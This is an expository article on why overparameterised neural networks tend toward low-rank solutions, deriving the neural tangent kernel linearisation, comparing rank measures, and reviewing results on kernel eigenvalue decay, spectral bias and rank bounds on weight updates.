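# Why overparameterised neural networks tend toward low-rank solutions: the neural tangent kernel account and its limits

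## Rank, overparameterised networks and the linearised model

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Training starts from random weights (the initialisation) and changes them by gradient descent. Each step calculates how the error on the training examples responds to a slight change in each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Many networks are *overparameterised*, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data exactly, so countless settings of the weights give zero training error.

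The training data alone cannot single out one of these settings, but the one that training reaches often has a simple structure, in which a few directions account for most of what the network learned. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation*, reproduce measurements from 2024 on four networks: a purely linear one, a plain multilayer network, the convolutional image classifier VGG and the vision transformer ViT-B. Training enlarged a small share of the singular values of the weight change in the next-to-last layer of all four and left the rest small. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) has since analysed two-layer nonlinear networks in which each step of gradient descent changes the first layer mostly within a low-dimensional subspace. The theory is still well behind the measurements.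 According to Balzano and colleagues, it covers almost nothing beyond deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers.

One explanation is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical description of very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. In that setting, training becomes a linear problem with an exact solution, the one that changes the weights least. Whether the solution with the least change is also the simplest, and whether the simplest is low-rank, depends on the matrix in question and how its rank is measured.

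### Rank, stable rank and effective rank

Any matrix acts on a vector by rotating or reflecting it, stretching it by separate factors along perpendicular axes, and then rotating or reflecting it again. The stretch factors are the *singular values*, written σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The *rank* is the number of nonzero singular values. A matrix of rank one sends every input onto a single line, however large the matrix is.

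Rank is a clean notion and a poor measurement. A random square matrix has full rank with probability one, and adding a speck of noise to a rank-one matrix almost always gives a full-rank matrix. *Sampling from large matrices* contrasts rank in this respect with the norms of a matrix, which small perturbations do not ruin, and relaxes it into a ratio of two such norms. This ratio is the *stable rank*, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm:

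stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. The spectral norm is σ₁. The stable rank lies between 1 and the rank and changes continuously with the matrix, as *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes.

The *effective rank* comes from Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*. Divide each singular value by their sum, so that the results pₖ add up to one like probabilities, and take the exponential of the entropy:

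effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

It also lies between 1 and the rank, and it equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are the same size.

Take the matrix with rows (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1). Its singular values are 4, 2 and 0.1.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | three non-zero singular values | 3 |
| Stable rank | (16 + 4 + 0.01) / 16 | 1.25 |
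| Effective rank | shares 0.656, 0.328, 0.016; entropy 0.710 | 2.03 |

Replacing the 0.1 with zero lowers the rank to 2 and the effective rank to 1.89, but the stable rank stays at 1.25 to two decimals.

The two softer measures, stable rank and effective rank, can differ widely. Consider a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of size 1. Its rank is 101 and its stable rank is 2, but its effective rank is about 89, because the entropy gives substantial weight to the many small values. Trained weight matrices often look like this, with a few large singular values on top of many smaller ones left over from random initialisation, so they can count as low-rank by stable rank but not by effective rank.

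### Five objects that may be low-rank

"The network is low-rank" can refer to at least five things.

1. The final weight matrix of a layer, W.
2. The weight update ΔW = W − W₀, where W₀ is the matrix at initialisation.
3. The hidden features: a matrix with one row per training example and one column per neuron, holding the outputs of a layer.
4. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all training outputs with respect to all weights, or the kernel built from it.
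5. The function's dependence on its input. A network may take a thousand input numbers and respond only to changes along three directions in that thousand-dimensional space.

The literature covers all of these. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts earlier work on low-rank bias into studies of the Jacobian, weight matrices, features and their Gram matrix (the inner products between the feature vectors of different examples). Balzano and colleagues treat weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning adapters separately. These distinctions matter because a result about one object does not carry over to another without a further argument.

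When training starts from a full-rank matrix, the weight update and the final matrix cannot both be strictly low-rank. If W₀ is a random, full-rank 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and training adds an update of rank 5, the final matrix still has rank at least 995. The same is true of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank update to a full-rank matrix. Conversely, a final matrix of rank 5 requires an update of rank at least 995, because training has to cancel nearly all of W₀.

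Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, studied two-layer networks on data with one dominant direction and showed that two rank-one terms dominate the gradient for the input weights. They analysed both the scaling that leads to the kernel regime and the mean-field scaling that does not, so a low-rank gradient is weak evidence about which regime a network is in. It also doesn't determine the rank of the total update ΔW, since a thousand rank-two steps can add up to a full-rank matrix unless they share their directions. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* makes a related distinction between its result about each update and earlier results on the stable rank of the weights at convergence.

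Features and weights can differ in rank because of the nonlinear function between layers. In a deep linear network, low-rank weight matrices force the activations and gradients to be low-rank. They no longer guarantee this once a nonlinear function acts on each entry. Low-rank features may also only reflect low-rank data, since even a full-rank first layer cannot increase the data's rank before the nonlinearity acts.

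If the first weight matrix has rank 3, the function can respond to at most three input directions. However, later layers may cancel directions that the first layer passes on, so a function that responds to few directions can still have a first matrix of high rank. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines a proposed relation that would rule this out, in which W₁ᵀW₁ for the first-layer matrix W₁ is proportional to a power of a matrix built from the function's gradients with respect to its input. In its experiment, networks of depth 2 to 5 and width 64 learned a target that varied along few directions, and the singular values of W₁ reflected those directions more accurately as the number of training points grew. However, training used weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step and so by itself removes whatever the loss does not maintain. It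 is hard to tell from that experiment how much of the match comes from the fitting and how much from the decay.

### Deriving the linearised model

The NTK bears most directly on the fourth object, the Jacobian, and all its other implications for rank follow from that matrix. The derivation follows *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023). The network's output on input x is f(x; θ), where θ is the list of all p weights and θ₀ is their values at initialisation. We assume that the output is a single number and that there are n training pairs of inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, with p larger than n.

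First replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · δ,  with δ = θ − θ₀

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) contains, for each of the p weights, the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. The approximation is linear in the weights but not in x, because the gradient depends nonlinearly on x. Fitting it is in effect ordinary linear regression with the p entries of the gradient as input features. The random draw of θ₀ fixes those features before training starts.

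Now stack the n gradients as the rows of the Jacobian J, which has n rows and p columns. With f₀ the vector of initial outputs on the training inputs and y the vector of targets, the training residual is

r = f₀ + Jδ − y

Under the squared loss ½‖r‖², the gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀr. If the steps of gradient descent are infinitesimally small, the weights obey

dδ/dt = −Jᵀr

The residual changes only through δ, so multiplying by J gives an equation for the residual alone:

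dr/dt = −JJᵀr = −Θr

The n × n matrix Θ = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel on the training set. Its entry for inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is the inner product of their gradients, ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) · ∇f(xⱼ; θ₀). A large positive entry means that a step that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other. The equation no longer contains the p weights, of which there may be billions.

For a network trained with infinitesimal steps, dr/dt = −Θr is exact at every moment if Θ is computed from the current weights. The only approximation is holding Θ at its initial value. Training is called lazy, or in the *kernel regime*, when Θ stays almost fixed, and is called *feature learning*, or the rich regime, when the hidden representations change substantially and Θ changes with them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list this contrast among the simplifying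 limits on which they expect a theory of deep learning to rest.

With Θ fixed the equation has an explicit solution:

r(t) = exp(−Θt) r(0)

Along each eigenvector of Θ the error decays at a rate set by the eigenvalue, which is what shapes the learned function. If all eigenvalues are positive, the residual goes to zero and the model fits the data exactly. If one of them is zero, the error along its eigenvector never shrinks at all. Integrating the equation for the weights then gives their total change:

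δ(∞) = JᵀΘ⁻¹(y − f₀)

This is the *minimum-norm solution*: of all weight changes that fit the data, it has the smallest sum of squares. To see why, note that each step of training is a combination of the rows of J, so δ(∞) is one too. Let δ′ be any other change that fits the data. Both produce the same training outputs, so J(δ′ − δ(∞)) = 0, and the difference between them is perpendicular to every row of J and therefore to δ(∞). By Pythagoras,

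‖δ′‖² = ‖δ(∞)‖² + ‖δ′ − δ(∞)‖²

and δ′ is the longer of the two.

A linearised model with two weights and one training example shows how gradient descent finds the smallest change in weights that fits the data. Suppose the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (2, 1) and the output must rise by 5. Any weight change (a, b) with 2a + b = 5 fits the example. Here Θ = 2² + 1² = 5, and the formula gives (2, 1), whose squared length is 5. The alternatives (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) have squared lengths of 6.25 and 25. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the direction (2, 1), so it reaches neither alternative.

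The same argument works with finite steps, as Balzano and colleagues show for ordinary linear regression. Every iterate equals the starting point plus a combination of the data vectors. If gradient descent starts at zero, it ends at the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. From any other start, it ends at the exact fit nearest to that start. This is the standard example of *implicit bias*, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

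On a new input x, the trained linearised model predicts

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f₀)

where f₀(x) is the initial output on x and Θ(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. Apart from the terms that come from the random initial function, this is kernel regression with no penalty term, a method much older than the NTK.

### Minimum norm is not minimum rank

Gradient descent here minimises the squared length of δ, which is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of each layer's weight update, plus the squared changes of any biases. Each squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the update's squared singular values, which does not measure rank, the number of nonzero singular values. If anything, squaring favours spreading the update over more singular values, because one singular value of 2 contributes 4 to the sum, while two of size 1 contribute only 2 together.

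A low-dimensional training path also does not imply a low-rank ΔW. The path stays in an n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space, but this describes δ as one long list of numbers, not the rank of a weight matrix. For example, the multiples of the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix form a one-dimensional subspace, and all of them except zero have rank 1,000. Showing that a particular layer's ΔW is low-rank requires looking at how that layer's gradient is built.

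Minimising rank can conflict with minimising norm. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, recounts the hope that some norm, perhaps a different one for each architecture, would play the same role in neural networks as the Euclidean norm does in linear regression. He then proves that in some cases of matrix factorisation, where a linear network is trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, gradient descent drives every norm towards infinity while the rank essentially falls towards its minimum. These cases lie outside the kernel regime, so they do not contradict the derivation, but they show that finding a small-norm solution and finding a low-rank solution are separate claims that need separate evidence.

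### When the approximation holds

The linearised model is accurate if the gradients ∇f hardly change over the distance that the weights must travel to fit the data. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, who introduced the kernel, proved that great width can bring this about. In their set-up the initial weights are independent standard Gaussians, and each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the number of neurons feeding into it. With one hidden layer of m neurons and a nonlinear function φ, the network is

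f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

Changing any one weight changes the output by order 1/√m times as much. There are on the order of m weights, so Θ, the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, is of order one. The output can therefore change by a fixed amount while each weight changes only by order 1/√m. Changes this small barely affect any neuron's response, so Θ, which is an average over neurons, barely changes either.

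Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems for networks of any fixed depth, taking the hidden widths to infinity one after another. The first shows that the NTK at initialisation converges to a deterministic kernel, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights. The second shows that the NTK stays at that limit during training. The second theorem assumes a smooth nonlinear function, which formally excludes ReLU, max(0, x), but Jacot and colleagues doubted that the assumption was needed and used ReLU in their own experiments. In one 2018 experiment, they trained networks of depth 4 for 200 steps. The kernel visibly grew at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000.

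Bahri and colleagues report that the gap between the network's output and that of its linearised version shrinks like 1/√m, as does the change in Θ. This requires the smallest eigenvalue of Θ to be positive and the learning rate (the step size) to stay below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Above that threshold, even a very wide network leaves the kernel regime, though it can still train. In the simplest model that Bahri and colleagues analyse, the error first grows, the kernel then shrinks until the learning rate is small enough for it, and training converges in a different region of weight space.

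Width turns out not to be the essential ingredient. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, multiplied the output of a model by a factor α, with the initial output set to zero. When α is large, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to fit the targets, and over so short a distance almost any smooth function looks linear. For squared loss they give a sufficient condition for lazy training:

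‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1

Here h(w₀) is the model's output at the initial weights, Dh its first derivative (the Jacobian) and D²h its second derivative. The first factor measures how far the output has to move, and the rest compares the model's curvature with its slope. Scaling the output by α divides the whole expression by α. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move a distance of order 1/α, and their path differs from the linearised path only by order 1/α². The argument applies to essentially any differentiable model, not only wide neural networks.

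This also explains why infinite width does not by itself imply the kernel regime. If the factor in front of the sum above is 1/m instead of 1/√m, the condition no longer holds as m grows. The neurons keep moving substantially however many there are, which is the mean-field limit. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) say in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the regime of an infinitely wide network depends on initialisation scale, learning rate and width together.

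In 2019 Chizat and colleagues also compared the two regimes by training a network with twenty hidden neurons on fifteen points whose targets came from a network with three. With small initial weights, the neurons moved far and recovered the directions of the original three. With large initial weights, they hardly moved and fitted the points just as well, but did not find those directions. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, did worse as the researchers pushed them into the lazy regime. Seven years later Lavie and colleagues still describe practical networks as often operating far from the kernel limit.

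Training is guaranteed to fit any set of targets only if Θ is invertible, which requires the Jacobian J to have full rank n. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel is positive-definite for inputs on a sphere, provided the network has a hidden layer and its nonlinear function is not a polynomial. Θ can then be low-rank only in the sense that a few eigenvalues are much larger than the others. How low the effective rank is also depends on whether it is measured on Θ or J, because the eigenvalues of Θ are the squares of the singular values of J. If J has singular values 10 and 1, its effective rank is 1.36, while that of Θ is 1.06.

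The other consequence is that if Θ stays fixed, training does not change its rank, by whichever measure. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) states that fixed-kernel analyses are not designed to capture a fall in effective dimension between initialisation and the fitted model. The hidden features also stay fixed. The kernel regime can therefore explain concentration on a few directions only through the eigenvalues of Θ at initialisation or the small updates that training adds to the weights.

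## What the kernel's eigenvalues say about the function learned

The kernel account is at its most convincing when the object in question is the learned function. With Θ fixed, the training error splits into n components, one along each eigenvector of Θ, and each component shrinks without affecting the others. If λ is the eigenvalue and η the learning rate, then after t steps

error along the eigenvector = exp(−ηλt) × its initial value

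This is the earlier solution for r(t), with time counted in steps. *GAC-PINN* (2026), a paper on networks for physical equations, also uses this form. The exponential is an approximation, because each finite step multiplies the component by 1 − ηλ, which is close to exp(−ηλ) when ηλ is small.

Suppose a kernel on three training examples has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01. The learning rate is 0.001, and the initial error has size 1 along each eigenvector.

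| Steps | Error left, λ = 100 | Error left, λ = 1 | Error left, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7% | 95% | 99.95% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 0.7% | 95% |
| 500,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

After 50 steps the network has fitted one direction and barely started on the others. At step 5,000 the change in its outputs lies almost entirely in a plane, although the kernel has rank 3. On new inputs, the prediction follows the kernel regression formula with each eigenvector's contribution multiplied by the same factor, 1 − exp(−ηλt), so stopping early gives a kernel regression in which directions with small eigenvalues contribute almost nothing.

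Weak directions also require larger weight changes. By the minimum-norm formula, removing an error of size 1 along an eigenvector takes a weight change of length 1/√λ, which is 0.1, 1 and 10 for the three directions here. If training runs to the end, the third direction therefore accounts for 99% of the squared distance that the weights move, even though gradient descent fits it last.

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves that two-layer ReLU networks converge faster in directions where the kernel's eigenvalue is larger. On evenly spread data, the large eigenvalues belong to slowly varying functions, so a network learns coarse patterns before fine ones, which is called "spectral bias".

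### Why the eigenvalues decay

All this matters only if the eigenvalues really are very unequal. Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, give a fairly direct way to see why they are. They scale the inputs to length one and choose the initialisation so that the input to every neuron has variance one. In the infinite-width limit, each entry of the kernel is then a power series in the inner product of the two inputs:

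Θ(x, x′) = c₀ + c₁(x · x′) + c₂(x · x′)² + …

None of the coefficients is negative. They depend on the network's depth and on its activation function, the nonlinear function applied at each neuron.

The constant c₀ contributes a matrix whose entries are all equal, with a single non-zero eigenvalue, nc₀. Its eigenvector is the vector of ones, the mean direction. The trace of the whole kernel is n(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …), so the largest eigenvalue is at least a fixed fraction of the trace, however many examples there are. With one hidden layer, that fraction is at least 44% for ReLU and 92% for the sigmoid. Murray and colleagues define effective rank as the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which differs from Roy and Vetterli's entropy-based definition. Because Θ = JJᵀ, this equals the stable rank of the Jacobian. For the shallow ReLU network, the effective rank is at most about 2.3.

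That number describes the mean direction, from which we learn very little. A step that raises the output on one example tends to raise it on all of them, so the network first learns the average of the targets. To see anything else, Murray and colleagues subtract the constant and look at the remaining, centred kernel.

The next term is c₁ times XXᵀ, the data's Gram matrix, where X holds one input per row. The other terms can only add to the largest eigenvalue, so the centred kernel's largest eigenvalue is at least c₁ times that of XXᵀ. Dividing the trace by this gives

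effective rank of centred NTK ≤ effective rank of XXᵀ × (c₁ + c₂ + …)/c₁

In *NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, Montúfar (2024) puts the last factor at about 1.7 for a shallow ReLU network. If the Gram matrix of a set of photographs has effective rank 10, the centred kernel has effective rank at most 17, however many photographs there are. The bound requires c₁ to be non-zero, so it fails for a bell-shaped activation function without biases, where c₁ is zero. Murray and colleagues also prove a version for shallow ReLU networks at initialisation whose width is finite and proportional to the number of examples.

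Experiments from 2022 compared 200 photographs from the Caltech101 collection with 200 points of isotropic Gaussian noise, using networks of width 500 and depths 2 and 5. Every network's kernel had one dominant eigenvalue, which stood out more in the deeper networks. The remaining eigenvalues fell steeply for the photographs and gradually for the noise. The architectures were the same, so this difference came from the data.

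Shukla (2025), in *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant*, has since measured the effective rank of the kernel for larger image classifiers at initialisation, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. Shukla uses yet another definition of effective rank, the squared trace divided by the squared Frobenius norm, and finds values between 1.0 and 1.3 for samples of 1,000 to 50,000 images. Shukla proves that for large samples this ratio approaches the squared average of Θ(x, x) divided by the average of Θ(x, x′)² over pairs of different inputs. A value near 1 therefore means that the kernel between two unrelated images is typically about as large as the kernel of an image with itself. The measure again mostly reflects the mean direction, and the smaller eigenvalues barely affect it. A kernel with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1 has an effective rank of 1.21, although a network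 may need all hundred of the small ones to fit its labels.

The link with the data's Gram matrix is tighter early in training. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks on well-behaved random inputs with d coordinates. When only the first layer trains, the initial kernel is close to

(ζ²XXᵀ + ν²11ᵀ)/d

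where 1 is the vector of ones, ζ depends on the activation function, and ν depends on the activation function and the data's covariance. This is the kernel of linear regression with an intercept. The error of the approximation is smaller than the kernel itself by a power of d, and on well-conditioned data the network keeps imitating the linear model until the linear model has converged. In an experiment with 50 input coordinates and 20,000 training examples, the two had indistinguishable losses for the first 1,000 steps. The theorem allows networks with fewer neurons than training examples, and it permits them to leave the kernel regime later.

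A linear function with one output varies along only one direction in input space. The function learned at this early stage therefore has rank one, even if the kernel has d eigenvalues of similar size.

The activation function's smoothness controls the tail of the spectrum. A kink like ReLU's produces coefficients c_p that fall slowly with p, while a smooth function produces coefficients that fall very fast. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere, the kernel's eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine waves, and all harmonics of the same frequency k share an eigenvalue. For two-layer networks and inputs with d coordinates, the rates that Murray and colleagues derive become:

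| Activation function | Coefficient c_p | Eigenvalue at frequency k |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with biases | of order p^(−3/2) | of order k^(−d) |
| tanh | at most of order exp(−π√(p−1)/2) | at most of order k^(−d+3/2) exp(−π√k/2) |
| Gaussian of variance σ², with biases | of order p^(1/2) (1+σ²)^(−p) | at most of order k^(−d+2) (1+σ²)^(−k) |

*Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) finds that each additional derivative of the activation function lowers the exponent of k in the eigenvalue decay by 2. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes the decay for infinitely smooth activations such as tanh and GELU as exponential, which makes learning high frequencies prohibitively slow in the kernel regime.

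*Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) shows that the kernel's eigenvalues decay at the same rate for deep ReLU networks as for shallow ones. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) shows that, when the network has biases, the eigenvalues fall no faster than k^(−d) at any depth, so infinitely many are non-zero.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates*, removed the restriction to uniform data on a sphere. For deep ReLU networks and a broad class of input distributions on d-dimensional space, the i-th eigenvalue is of order

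i^(−(d+1)/d)

The proof appends a constant coordinate to each input in place of the bias, then projects the result onto a sphere in d + 1 dimensions. On this sphere, the eigenvalues fall like k^(−(d+1)), and the number of harmonics up to frequency k grows like k^d. Combining these two rates gives the exponent. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same rate in its own setting.

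The exponent gives less support to the low-rank account when the data fill a high-dimensional space, because the eigenvalues of a ReLU network's kernel then decay slowly. With one input coordinate the exponent is −2, so the thousandth eigenvalue is a millionth of the first, ignoring constants. With a thousand coordinates it is −1.001, and the thousandth eigenvalue is still about a thousandth of the first. The steep spectra that Murray and colleagues measured on photographs must therefore be due more to the photographs' own covariance than to the activation function.

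### Information and nuisance spaces

A kernel with a few large eigenvalues helps generalisation only if the labels lie mostly along the corresponding eigenvectors. *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure* (Oymak, Fabian and colleagues, 2019) builds a theory of generalisation on this condition. It takes the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian and chooses a cut-off α. The left singular vectors with singular values of at least α span the *information space*, and the others span the *nuisance space*. A vector in either space contains one number for each class on each training example.

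Oymak and colleagues first illustrate the idea with plain linear regression on 200 examples with 500 features. The clean feature matrix has rank 5, with all five singular values equal to 1, and Gaussian noise corrupts both the features (σ = 0.2) and the labels (σ = 2). The test error drops within a few iterations and then slowly rises. When they split this error, the part within the five clean directions falls quickly, and the part in the other 195 grows slowly as the model fits noise.

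The gap between the signal and noise eigenvalues explains the timing. Standard random-matrix formulas give values near 1.1 for the five signal eigenvalues of XXᵀ and between about 0.01 and 0.27 for the other 195. The model therefore learns even the fastest noise direction about four times more slowly than the signal, and the slowest about eighty times more slowly. For a period during training, it has learned nearly all of the signal but only part of the noise.

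The main theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and K classes, in which only the hidden layer trains. Write y for the label vector, scaled to length √n, and Π_N y for the part of it in the nuisance space. After a number of steps proportional to 1/α₀², where α₀ is the cut-off, the classification error on new data is with high probability at most

2‖Π_N y‖/√n + (12B√K/√n) × (‖J_I⁺ y‖ + (Γ/α₀)‖Π_N y‖) + smaller terms

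The first term is a bias from labels the network has not had time to fit. The second is a variance that grows with the distance the weights travel. J_I⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the Jacobian restricted to the information space. It divides each component of the labels by the corresponding singular value, which gives the same 1/√λ factor as in the three-eigenvalue example. B bounds the first two derivatives of the activation function, and Γ sets the length of training. The smaller terms shrink with more data, longer training and greater width.

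Lowering the cut-off moves directions from the nuisance space into the information space. This reduces the bias, but the variance may rise and training takes longer. The required width also grows as the eighth power of the inverse cut-off, so halving the cut-off multiplies the width by 256. If the cut-off can stay fixed relative to the scale of the data, a width of order log n is enough. Earlier guarantees required very large widths because they depended on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, which can be close to zero.

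The clearest case is clustered data. Suppose there are K classes, each made of C clusters. If all points in a cluster coincide, there are only KC different inputs with K outputs each, so the Jacobian has rank at most K²C, and the labels lie entirely in the information space. With three classes of two clusters each, the rank is at most 18, however many examples there are. The theorem for this case allows some spread within clusters, but the standard deviation must be at most about K/n, where n is the number of examples and the cluster centres have length one. For three classes and 10,000 examples, that limit is 0.0003, far smaller than the spread in any real collection of photographs.

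For the experiments, Oymak and colleagues took 9,999 CIFAR-10 images of cars, planes and birds and trained a ResNet-20 on them with squared loss and without batch normalisation. The information space consisted of the top 50 singular directions out of about 30,000. They computed how much of the label vector lies in that space, using the Jacobian before training and again after it. In terms of squared length, the shares were:

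| Training run | Initial Jacobian | Final Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, stochastic gradient descent | 52.4% | 97.4% |
| Clean labels, Adam optimiser | 49.3% | 99.4% |
| Half the labels wrong, stochastic gradient descent | 34.5% | 56.4% |

Even the initial figures are far above the 0.17% of squared length that a random vector would have in 50 of 30,000 directions, but a good part of them probably comes from the mean direction. Each output's target is 1 on a third of the images and 0 elsewhere, so its average, the constant vector with entries 1/3, accounts for a third of its squared length. If the top 50 directions include these averages, as the power series suggests, then 33.3 percentage points of every figure in the table reflect only the class frequencies.

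The corrupted run fits this reading closely. Replacing half the labels with wrong ones, chosen evenly from the other two classes, shrinks the class signal to a quarter and its squared length to a sixteenth. With clean labels, the initial share is 19.1 points above what the averages contribute. A sixteenth of that is 1.2 points, so the corrupted run's initial share should be about 34.5%, which matches the table. When the averages are left out, the initial Jacobian captures only 29% of what distinguishes the classes in the first run, and the final Jacobian captures 96%.

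The training dynamics matched the theory. On clean labels, the error fell quickly in the information space and slowly in the nuisance space. With half the labels wrong, the test error was lowest after about 100 passes through the data, then rose steadily as the network fitted the corrupted labels. The rise came from the nuisance space, while the error in the information space stayed stable. Raising the share of wrong labels pushed more of the label vector into the nuisance space and raised the test error.

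These experiments support the picture of fast and slow directions better than they support the kernel regime. In that regime the Jacobian keeps its initial value, so the share of the labels in the information space would have stayed at 52.4%. The theorem does not cover a ResNet, but as an illustration, the initial Jacobian would make the bound's bias term alone 1.38, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The final Jacobian would make it 0.32, but by then the network had adapted that Jacobian to the same labels. Oymak and colleagues acknowledge that they observed this adaptation but did not prove it. They do prove a version of the bound for arbitrary starting weights, which allows for pretrained networks.

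### Stopping time, labels and weight matrices

Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel has full rank on a sphere, and Li and colleagues show that this also holds for any distinct inputs to a deep ReLU network with biases. Low rank here therefore means that training has not yet fitted some directions, and the number left depends on when training stops. By step t, gradient descent has largely fitted the directions with ηλt above 1. Under the decay rate of Li and colleagues, the number of fitted directions grows like t^(d/(d+1)) until it reaches n. Doubling that number takes four times the training time with one input coordinate, but only slightly more than twice the time with many.

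Stopping time also decides whether the solution is any good, at least with noisy targets and a fixed number of input coordinates. Li and colleagues show that a very wide network stopped at the right moment learns at the best possible rate for targets of a given smoothness. If it trains to the end on uniform data on a sphere, its error does not fall like any power of n. So the few-directions argument is really about early stopping, and it cannot explain why networks trained to zero error would generalise. (Results on harmless overfitting, as Li and colleagues point out, let the input dimension grow with the sample.)

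Recent measurements confirm that networks learn the strong directions first, but not that good networks stay within a few directions. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) studied language models of the Llama 2 type trained on short stories and similar models trained to predict pixels. It tracked the average kernel eigenvalue, as a share of the kernel's trace, weighting each eigenvector by its share of the current error. In the three-eigenvalue example, this number starts at 0.33, falls to 0.005 once the network has fitted the first direction, and falls to 0.0001 after the second. In the real models it fell by orders of magnitude, as spectral bias predicts. Small models levelled off, while larger models reached further into the weak directions and had lower losses. The paper also found that feature learning helped the models reach those directions. If so, better models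 fit more directions, and the fast decay of the kernel's eigenvalues is partly an obstacle that training has to overcome.

The initial kernel Θ also depends only on the inputs, the architecture and the random weights, not on the labels. If the same photographs are labelled first as animal or vehicle and then by whether their file number is odd, Θ is identical for both tasks. Its eigenvalues therefore cannot explain why a network learns the first task easily and can only memorise the second. The explanation must come from how the labels align with the eigenvectors. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) reports that true labels lie mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. This alignment is a property of natural images and the categories people sort them into, and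 the kernel theory takes it as given.

A low-rank Jacobian does not constrain any single weight matrix to low rank, because its few directions lie in the space of all the weights. Even the mean direction alone can give a weight matrix a high-rank update. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the output on one example with respect to the first-layer matrix has rank one, since it is the product of a column with one entry per neuron and the input written as a row. Raising the average output moves the first-layer matrix along the sum of these gradients over all n examples. Different examples activate different neurons, so the columns differ, and the sum can have any rank up to the smallest of n, the number of neurons and the number of input coordinates.

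## What kernel-regime training does to the weight matrices

The gradient for one training example has rank one in every fully connected layer, not just the first. Such a layer takes a vector h of incoming activations, one number per neuron of the layer before, and computes z = Wh. A small change to the weight in row a and column b changes only entry a of z, by h_b times the change. Let g be the *backward signal*, the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to the entries of z. The derivative of the output with respect to that one weight is then g_a h_b, and the derivatives for the whole layer form an outer product, a column times a row:

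∂f/∂W = ghᵀ

In the kernel regime g and h keep their initial values for each training example. The minimum-norm formula, δ(∞) = JᵀΘ⁻¹(y − f₀), adds up the n gradients with coefficients αᵢ, the entries of Θ⁻¹(y − f₀). For a single layer this gives

ΔW = α₁g₁h₁ᵀ + α₂g₂h₂ᵀ + … + αₙgₙhₙᵀ

A sum of n rank-one matrices, one per training example, has rank at most n. The same bound holds when the network has several outputs. Each example then has one backward signal per output, but all of these signals multiply the same activations, so the terms for that example still sum to a matrix of rank at most one.

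The bound depends on g and h staying fixed. If they drift, each training step adds n new outer products, and the total after T steps can have rank up to nT. The first layer is an exception because its incoming activations are the inputs, which training doesn't change, so under plain gradient descent its total update has rank at most n in any regime.

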